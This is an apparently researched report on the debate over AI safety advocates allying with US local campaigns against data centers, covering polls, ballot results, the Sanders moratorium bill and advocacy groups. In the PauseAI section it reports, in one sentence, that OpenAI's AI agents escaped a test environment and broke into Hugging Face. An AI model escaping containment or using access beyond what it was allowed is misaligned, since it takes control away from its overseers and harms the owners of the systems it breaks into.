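# Whether AI safety advocates should join campaigns against data centers

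## What are the campaigns against data centers, and why do they matter to AI safety advocates?

Since 2025, residents of towns and counties across the United States have organized to stop companies from building data centers, the buildings full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI). Most object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and the loss of land. Over the same period, AI safety advocates, a much smaller group that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, have pressed governments to slow or control the technology. The advocates would also like to see some of this construction stopped, but they disagree about whether to join the residents' campaigns.

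### Data centers, training and compute

Data centers existed before modern AI, and they also store web pages, bank records and films. AI has made them larger, and operators of the largest sites now plan in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had secured 8 GW at a planned campus in Ohio, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*, which retells a CNBC report. The first capacity is due in 2028.

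AI companies use data centers for both training and inference. Training builds a model and creates most of its capabilities. Software feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The largest training runs use enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. A single answer takes little computing power, but a company with hundreds of millions of users needs whole buildings for inference alone. The same hardware can often do both, so a town that rejects a data center may not know which it would have been used for.

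The computing power used to train or run an AI model is called compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its developers increase its compute, data and size together, and companies have since spent heavily, expecting the curve to continue. Compute also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a model can work at once. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a shortage of compute would slow progress without necessarily stopping it. But unlike better algorithms, more compute requires large buildings and power lines, and a county board can refuse permission for both.

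AI safety advocates fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that competition between companies and countries will lead developers to ignore warning signs. Some expect human extinction if this goes wrong; others worry more about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Many advocates want independent testing of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), laws that hold developers to their safety plans, and controls on who can buy advanced chips. Others want an international agreement against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Groups such as PauseAI and StopAI want companies to stop developing more powerful AI now. These concerns and demands have little to do with electricity bills or water use.

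### How large the campaigns are

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, found that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on. Organizers there also object to pollution and to developers often choosing sites in Black communities. Elsewhere, residents complain about noise and about deals that officials negotiated in secret. The opposition extends well beyond people who live near the sites. In a survey Fortune (2026) reported in June, only 8% of the Americans who oppose data centers live near one.

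Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centers, counted 396 active local groups at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) repeats these figures and reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have a ban or a moratorium (a temporary legal halt to approving or building data centers). After March the number of groups barely grew, reaching 843 by the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), although protesters staged 142 demonstrations in 42 states on one July weekend.

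Three organizations have tried to estimate the value of the projects that the campaigns stopped, but they count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed". Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and the free summary does not explain how the group decides that opposition was the cause. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) is stricter in one respect, because the outlet's data service, Heatmap Pro, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its staff find them by continuously surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. The third count comes from Relae. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives the number of projects stopped, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a dollar value that apparently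 belongs to the same count. The Data Center Watch total for 2025 comes from Fortune (2026).

| Count | Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, canceled | 2026, to about the end of September | not given | at least $260 billion |
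| Heatmap Pro, canceled | July–September 2026 | not given | about $130 billion |
| Relae, stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

For the first half of 2026, the figures are roughly consistent, with about $198 billion in projects blocked or delayed, including roughly $130 billion canceled. For the third quarter, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks its own figure is still too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost.

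All of these numbers may overstate the campaigns' effect, though. Developers also cancel projects because they cannot get power, tenants or loans, so a cancellation that follows protests may have another cause. The dollar values are for announced projects, and the data vendor Cleanview points out that companies announce far more than they build. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) instead uses satellite images to record the month when foundations and steel go up. By that measure, developers started building 8.4 GW of capacity from July through September, down 28% from a record spring, and then had their second-busiest month ever in October. About 58 GW is now under construction in the United States, compared with 65 GW already operating.

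Individual victories vary just as much. In February the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to reject a 27,000-square-foot data center less than two weeks after the proposal became public, with more than 300 people packed into a room for 80. A building of that size would almost certainly never have trained a frontier model. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion project, Fortune reported, but construction began within weeks. The campus will serve Oracle and OpenAI, and Cleanview saw work start on the campus's third building in October.

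The larger wins have been at the state level. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers that draw 50 MW or more. *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes all such measures, reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 MW or more in August and halted their environmental permits in September. Texas matters more than New York here because 25% to 30% of planned American capacity would be built there. Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, has banned data centers.

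### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell 2026) lists outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and bans on anything above 25 MW in four other Ohio towns. One Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add an extra review for industrial projects.

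These results are better evidence of public opinion than of how much construction the measures will stop. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026), written by lawyers for developers, explains that many of the measures apply only above a size threshold or last for a short period such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. A 25 MW cap would still block any large training site, which needs many times that much power.

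The elections for office held that day may matter more. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and had flipped 44 House seats and nine Senate seats by 19 November, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News. In a CNBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers an important or major issue in their choice, and 65% of that group voted for a Democrat for Congress, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. The poll doesn't show how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats already rated it as more important. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to stop all data center approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, favors a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would pay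 all utility costs and hire only union labor. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned US data center capacity, according to Cleanview.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

A federal bill comes closest to joining the two causes. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, first endorsed a national moratorium on data centers in December 2025, citing jobs and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). By the time he introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York were also talking about "the safety of humanity".

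The findings in U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include several arguments that AI safety advocates make. Sanders quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. He cites a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 signatories asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a later call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". He also notes that the heads of two leading AI developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would support a slowdown if others slowed too. Other findings concern predictions of mass unemployment, a boast by Larry Ellison about AI surveillance, and the electricity demand of a Meta site in Louisiana.

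The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" covers all the buildings and fixed equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common control. A site qualifies if its owner uses it "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", which the bill does not define. It also qualifies, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take 20 kilowatts or more each. Dense racks and liquid cooling are typical of AI chips, but a large scientific supercomputer would also qualify.

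From the day of enactment, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading such a site. The words "or proceed" make the bill much harsher than most descriptions suggest, because they would also stop work on half-built sites. Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them.

The halt would end only when Congress had passed laws that did all of the following, and that expressly lifted it:

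- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses from AI and spread the companies' wealth.
- Any data center built afterwards raises nobody's utility bills, does no harm to the climate or the environment, has the consent of the affected communities, takes no government subsidy and creates union jobs.

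Only one of these conditions addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and it covers only products on their way to release. Many advocates worry just as much about what a system might do inside the company training it. Under the reporting rules, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and finances, but not on the chips installed there or the models trained on them.

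A separate section would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list above. Since that list includes guarantees on jobs, subsidies and local consent, the ban would probably cover nearly every country at first, including allies. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the ban as the way to stop a global race.

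The bill has not come close to passing. The Senate version, S. 4214, was still in the Commerce Committee in August (LegiScan, *US SB4214*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, and by early November it had 20 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), another hostile opinion piece. On 17 November, after the election, members and members-elect urged passage at a press conference outside the Capitol hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) quotes Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, demanding a nationwide moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a prominent Republican, has called for his own moratorium before his party gives up control of the Senate (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in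 national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes within weeks. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects a similar proposal in the next Congress but is unsure how far it will get. Such a proposal would be hard to enact, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and President Trump, who wants more data centers, can veto whatever passes. Narrower bills that make data centers pay for their own grid connections look more likely to advance. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have also introduced a bill on AI development itself, which would impose a mandatory pause on systems above a set amount of training compute and permanently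 ban superintelligence. By early November it had 12 House cosponsors and had not had a hearing.

Sanders no longer separates the two causes. Two days after the election, he demanded a national moratorium and accused the technology companies of "wrecking the environment, gutting jobs and threatening humanity's future". Some AI safety advocates see this as the opportunity they have waited for, because a movement with hundreds of local groups and a record of winning votes has begun to repeat their warning. Others think joining would be a mistake, because they would be lending their credibility to claims about water and power bills that many of them believe are weak or false, in order to block buildings that companies may put up somewhere else.

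## Why do some AI safety advocates want to join?

In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race protested outside the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for a broader movement. Protests about superintelligence are usually small. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

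Campaigns against data centers draw far more people than AI safety does, and in far more places. By June, residents in and around New Florence, Missouri, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, were suing their county over a proposed Amazon data center. Sabrina Cope, an organizer there, told Heatmap that the county has voted Republican for as long as she can remember. In the Town of Oneonta, New York, more than 700 residents signed a petition for a ban. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, describes AI safety today as a set of islands and says, "We need an ocean to connect the islands." He sees campaigns like these as the movement that AI safety advocates have failed to build.

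Heatmap Pro has tracked how many voters share these residents' view. Its pollster, Embold Research, has texted registered voters across the country four times to ask, in the same words, whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and about 75% in August, when 61% were strongly opposed. The August poll had 2,045 respondents and a margin of error of 2.3 points, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 75 points among Democrats. In the larger May poll, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats also backed a national moratorium.

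Other pollsters have found much less opposition. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that in a May poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, 34% of registered voters would oppose a data center near their home and 38% would support one. In the same week as Heatmap's August poll, the research firm Public First found 46% opposed and 26% in favor, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers. More than a quarter of Public First's respondents took neither side, which could explain at most part of the gap between the two polls, because Heatmap found more people strongly opposed than Public First found opposed at all.

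The rise in opposition to local data centers is more reliable than any estimate of its level. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) also shows an increase, from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. So the campaigns do reach a large and growing public. But a crowded hearing helps AI safety advocates only if the people there will vote with them or listen to them.

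### Bargaining power

Alex McCoy, who leads work with left-wing allies at the political advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join with voters who have power of their own. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, claims to have raised $140 million to elect candidates who favor AI. McCoy also expects Congress to act on AI with or without AI safety advocates, and he thinks the organized groups that take part will shape the law.

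AI safety advocates have struggled to secure lasting regulation without allies, which supports the case for joining these campaigns. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some transparency from developers, and President Trump rescinded it. The European Union adopted an AI Act with testing requirements that AI safety advocates had championed, then began to weaken and delay it. Meanwhile, candidates who promised to halt data centers won major races in November.

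However, allies add bargaining power only while they stay, and developers can give them reasons to leave. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), by researchers at the University of Virginia, asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. It estimates that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 1.5% of the price of the $16 billion campus in Saline, Michigan. People may not behave as they say they would in a survey, but a developer could easily afford to test such an offer.

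Congress could also remove the complaint about power bills. The Union of Concerned Scientists identified 130 transmission projects, approved in 2024 in seven states of the PJM grid region, that exist only to connect private data centers. They cost about $4.3 billion, and utilities will recover more than 95% of that from all their customers. In August Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced the Fair Data Act, which would make data center companies pay for such upgrades. If it passed, many residents would have less reason to keep opposing data centers, and the companies could still train whatever models they liked.

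The alliance might still last long enough to influence one important vote, but AI safety advocates would need to get their own demands into the law before their partners settled.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would do AI safety advocates more harm than good. He thinks their best assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's loose support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He expects the movement to drop extinction risk from its agenda as it tries to satisfy all its members. He also doubts that the causes that draw crowds, such as data center moratoriums and child safety, make good policy. In September 2025 he warned that reasonable organizations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, also expects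 passionate people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm the advocates, and gives the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

Supporters of a broad movement reply that it can't push extinction any further down the public's list of worries about AI. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction already ranked last in every demographic group. McCoy calls the preference for quiet expert influence "anti-politics". Sherman says that advocates who refuse to take up popular causes are "stuck".

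The Seismic result addresses only part of the objection, because Leicht is mostly worried about what legislators leave out. The Sanders bill is the best available test of that concern. The broad coalition kept extinction in the bill's findings, but only one of the conditions for lifting the moratorium deals with dangerous AI.

Leicht has a point about credibility, but advocates can also lose it without data center campaigners. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs, a remark he later said he regretted. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, which condemned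 the attack.

Researchers at Social Change Lab have studied how an unpopular protest group affects its more moderate allies. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked this, but the researchers credit the protests with drawing much more attention to the issue, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the lab's report on AI, adds that violence can instead bring down a whole movement.

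Insulate Britain is a poor comparison for data center campaigns, though, because it and the moderate groups wanted the same thing. Rogers thinks the climate movement holds together because its members agree that the world should slow and reverse warming, even though they argue about tactics. Data center opponents and AI safety advocates don't share an aim like that. If a company abandons one county and builds in the next, the first county's residents get what they wanted, but the advocates gain nothing. PauseAI US tries to avoid this problem by welcoming people with any worry about AI, provided they accept its proposed solutions. But a resident who only wants to keep a data center out of town has little reason to accept those solutions.

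### Data centers as an introduction to AI risk

Sherman argues that people can come to share the aim later. His main concern is extinction, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father worries about AI at his office, a developer is building a data center behind the neighborhood school, and one of the children spends hours on ChatGPT. Sherman wants advocates to start with whichever of these bothers the family, then explain that companies are building systems they don't know how to control. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of the same problem, that a few unaccountable executives and investors hold too much power. On this view, the Sanders bill is a good teaching tool because someone who becomes interested in it over electricity costs will also come across the warnings from Hinton and other scientists.

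Andy Masley, a blogger who rebuts claims about AI's environmental harm, shares Sherman's fear of advanced AI but doubts that many people will make this shift. He thinks most opponents of data centers object to the buildings themselves. In March, Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone, asking about local data centers for the first time, and let opponents give reasons in their own words. According to The Washington Times (2026), 50% of opponents mentioned local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% living costs and 14% a negative view of AI. Masley points out that another 13% gave more specific concerns about AI. Some opponents may have given both kinds of answer, so between 14% and 27% mentioned AI.

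Masley also argues that opponents are not secretly trying to punish the technology companies. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings that pollsters ask about. He attributes the opposition to years of alarming and often misleading news stories about water and electricity. He admits that this explanation is convenient for him, since his own work is rebutting those stories.

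Other research suggests AI plays a larger role. Like Gallup, the Virginia researchers found that opponents most often wrote about water, resources and the environment. But when the researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, close to 80% of opponents said all five had affected their view. This is weak evidence, because people who agree to every item haven't shown which one matters. Public First's comparison is stronger evidence. Support for building more data centers in America exceeded opposition by 18 points when the stated purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but trailed it by 2 points when the purpose was training AI models. Some of this gap may come from people correctly guessing that AI data centers are larger and use more power.

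The most direct challenge to Masley comes from an experiment in which the Virginia researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a proposed data center by their opinion of the whole AI industry.

Both sides could be right, because disliking AI is different from fearing that people will lose control of it. Across its spring and summer surveys, Annenberg asked adults to rate AI's likely effects in 13 areas, and they were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Sherman would call these concerns more side roads, but they could just as easily lead people to support a privacy law.

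Annenberg's results also offer a rough test of whether data center campaigns change minds about AI. Local opposition rose by 12 points over four months that included the launch of the Sanders bill. In the same period, the share of people who expect AI to harm the country over the next decade went from 42% to 39%, a difference too small to be meaningful, and the share who think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the campaigns were making people worry about AI, these shares should have risen at least a little, although four months is a short time and Annenberg didn't ask about extinction.

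The closest thing to evidence that opponents of data centers want rules for AI models comes from AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). In June the institute, a nonprofit that polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a local data center. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With AI safety guardrails attached, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would allow it. So a sizable group of opponents cares about how companies develop AI, or at least finds the promise of safety reassuring, though voters might have responded just as well to a promise about water.

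This result suggests that many opponents would accept data centers in exchange for rules. That is awkward for advocates who want to stop construction, but more encouraging for those who mainly want the rules. Nobody has published a survey that follows the same people over time to see whether those who join a data center campaign later support laws on AI models.

Masley also thinks that people convinced by the campaigns that chatbots waste enormous amounts of water and power will often conclude that AI is useless too, and so never consider that it might become dangerous. He still sees an opportunity to "build bridges with everyday people", as long as advocates tell them plainly where they disagree.

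### Would a moratorium replace rules for AI models?

Masley's other objection is that voters would probably see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe, even though most moratoriums would barely slow the development of the most advanced models. A governor who has signed a moratorium can claim to have dealt with AI, and anyone who proposes a law on frontier models has to explain why the state needs a second AI bill.

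The moratoriums give some grounds for this fear. Oklahoma's proposed halt would last until November 2029, while regulators study water supply, utility rates, property values and where to build data centers. New Hampshire's bill would set up a legislative committee on environmental impacts. In New York, Governor Hochul told the state's environmental agency to prepare an environmental impact statement during her one-year pause. None of this work requires anyone to examine what companies do with the computers, so each state could finish its study, settle local complaints and lift the halt without learning anything about AI models.

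There is less evidence that moratoriums reduce public support for further regulation. After moratoriums had spread to many towns and counties, an Annenberg survey found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans wanted more government action on AI. But the survey ended on 19 July, five days after Hochul signed her order and before Governor Abbott acted in Texas, so it can't show what voters want once their own state has imposed a pause.

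Sanders, at least, has introduced both a data center moratorium and the bill to pause the training of the largest AI systems, so he has not treated the moratorium as a substitute for the pause. The pause bill has fewer House cosponsors than the moratorium, as Masley would predict, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Masley accepts that voters may get both kinds of law. He also says a national moratorium with strict export controls could be good policy, which is roughly what Sanders's moratorium bill proposes.

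### Karpf's bank shot

David Karpf (2026), who writes about the history of digital technology, makes a case for the campaigns in *The Data Center Bankshot* that doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind about AI. The title refers to a billiards shot that hits the target by bouncing a ball off the side of the table. Karpf was answering the columnist David Wallace-Wells, who had called data centers a distraction from the real fight over AI. Karpf agrees that the buildings' energy use isn't among his top ten worries about the technology, but he thinks opposing them works anyway.

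Karpf believes that AI companies are in a financial bubble. In his account, investors keep paying because they think AI will inevitably transform the world, and soon, and the companies sustain that belief with a steady stream of products and predictions. Local opposition slows data center construction, which makes that future look less certain, so investors pull out and the bubble bursts. Executives such as Altman and Elon Musk then lose much of their political power, and the public gets a chance to renegotiate how companies build and use AI.

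He chooses local politics because he thinks Congress passes few laws and Trump would veto a good one, but a county official might listen. Karpf compares this to victims of fake pornographic images using copyright claims, since platforms remove pictures faster for copyright infringement than for harassment.

Masley's polling doesn't undermine Karpf's argument, because Karpf cares only whether construction slows, and residents who object to noise can still slow it. He does need investors to notice the opposition, and there is some sign that they have. Peter Gardett, who runs an energy market research firm, told Heatmap that large asset managers take opposition to data centers "very seriously". He said that several big energy projects in the PJM region look fully financed on paper but are on hold until it becomes clearer how much power data centers there will need. The industry's trade group,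 the Data Center Coalition, has also started advertising campaigns in at least eight states, though it won't say what they cost.

Construction hasn't yet slowed for as long as Karpf's argument requires, since it picked up again in October after a slower summer. Masley thinks the companies spend such a small share of their revenue fighting the backlash because it doesn't worry them much.

Many AI safety advocates also have reason to be cautious about this argument because they expect AI to keep improving quickly. If it does, investors will have good reason to keep paying through the delays. An overvalued company can still be dangerous, so an advocate could welcome a crash that left less money for the next large training run. But a crash would not remove existing models or create rules for future ones, and it might make legislators see less need to regulate the industry.

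## What have the groups that want AI development paused or stopped done about data centers?

No group that demands a pause or permanent stop to AI development appears to have endorsed Sanders's moratorium bill, or to have joined a local campaign against a data center as an organization. Some of their members may well speak at county hearings as residents, but the groups mostly protest outside AI companies' offices and lobby for treaties and limits on AI models. Humans First, the organization that has campaigned hardest against data centers, grew out of talks with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and doesn't want a pause.

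### PauseAI's marches and sign-ups

PauseAI is a federation of volunteer groups in 17 countries. It wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding international treaty. PauseAI Global coordinates the federation, while PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

In mid-2026 Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, two of PauseAI Global's leaders, described a campaign that starts from a popular worry, as Sherman recommends, though the worry is about jobs rather than data centers (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Under the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job", volunteers talk first about employment and then about extinction. The French group held demonstrations in three cities at once, found six partner organizations and sent politicians an estimated 1,000 emails.

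PauseAI has also marched with people who care more about AI's present harms. In February it organized a march of more than 300 people in London with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning British group. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause at the closing assembly. But Da Rui and Fournes helped organize the march, and the people at the assembly had just spent an afternoon marching with PauseAI. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended and fears extinction from AI, wrote that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the mood was generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

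PauseAI has grown quickly since then, for reasons that have little to do with data centers. Around June, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in one week in September, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These figures come from a newspaper report that Formosa Deportiva republished. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. One of the organizers, Laiba Rehman, had paused her astrophysics studies to work on preventing extinction, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

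Not all the new volunteers share her priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out flyers in south London, people wanted to talk about children losing the ability to think for themselves and careless AI work in offices, though younger people were more likely to mention "killing everyone".

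In November PauseAI UK led another march through London. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reports that hundreds of people came and that the organizers called for a pause and tighter regulation. The three marchers it quotes all talked about superintelligence or extinction, and one wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems. The report mentions no demand about data centers. "Hundreds" is too vague to show whether September's sign-ups made the march bigger than February's.

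PauseAI US has the same basic aim. Holly Elmore founded it after the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause, and she wants a treaty to halt frontier AI development until there is representative oversight and companies can proceed safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. The group doesn't appear to have taken a public position on data centers or the Sanders bill.

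### Protests against the AI companies

Michaël Trazzi, who led the Stop the AI Race protest in March, asked for less than PauseAI does. He wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all the others did too. He had made a similar demand during a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in September 2025. Four months later a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about the idea, and he replied, "I think so."

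The March protest was larger than earlier American ones about AI safety, which had drawn around 25 people. Futurism reported that the marchers went from Anthropic to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi and others there were pleased that "we have Bernie on our side". Sanders hadn't yet introduced his bill, so they weren't endorsing it.

StopAI has demanded that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can) and permanently ban the technology, according to its description of itself in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. It is unclear whether StopAI has a position on data centers or the Sanders bill.

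Pull the Plug has come closest to making the residents' complaint about secret data center deals. It launched in January and has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, some of whom came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. Its organizers say an anonymous person working in the AI industry funds it. This autumn its members interrupted a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, and shouted that they had not consented to the industry's "build-out". It is unclear whether the group has campaigned against any particular site.

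### The research and policy organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has had the most direct contact with Sanders. Its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky met him at the institute's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. A month after the meeting, Sanders introduced the moratorium bill with its warnings about human survival. The timing suggests that the meeting may have influenced him, but he could also draw on Hinton and others. It is unclear whether the three men discussed data centers, or whether MIRI supports the bill.

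Yudkowsky wants to stop AI by restricting computing hardware. In a 2023 article for TIME, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and enforce the ban internationally. He would close these clusters even in towns that wanted them, but he did not object to ordinary data centers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organized both open letters that Sanders cites in the bill. Over 50,000 people had signed the later one, on superintelligence, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. But signing that letter doesn't commit anyone to supporting a halt on data center construction.

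The Future of Life Institute's own campaigns are about other subjects. In 2026 it said it would spend an initial six- or seven-figure sum in each of several states, including Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, to support laws on safety, privacy, jobs and health care. Michigan has had some of the largest local fights over data centers, so the institute could have made data centers a main issue there.

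ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the danger of superintelligence, has no clear position on data centers either. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is harder to classify. Its 2026 statement *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* describes its priorities as research on subjects such as AI's political influence and a new institute in Washington to help the Pentagon and intelligence agencies use frontier AI. An organization trying to help the military adopt AI is unlikely to lead protests against data centers, but CAIS helped start a group that now leads them.

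### Humans First

The idea came from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered technology for *War Room*, the show hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Allen worries most about transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. He considers it a threat to Christianity. He doesn't share the fear that AI will destroy everyone, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run CAIS, and says they began discussing the group that summer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

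In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated what became Humans First. A strategist for the group told reporters that CAIS had "incubated" it and lent it money, which it would repay from donations, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. By August the group hadn't repaid the loan, and its chair would not say how large the loan was.

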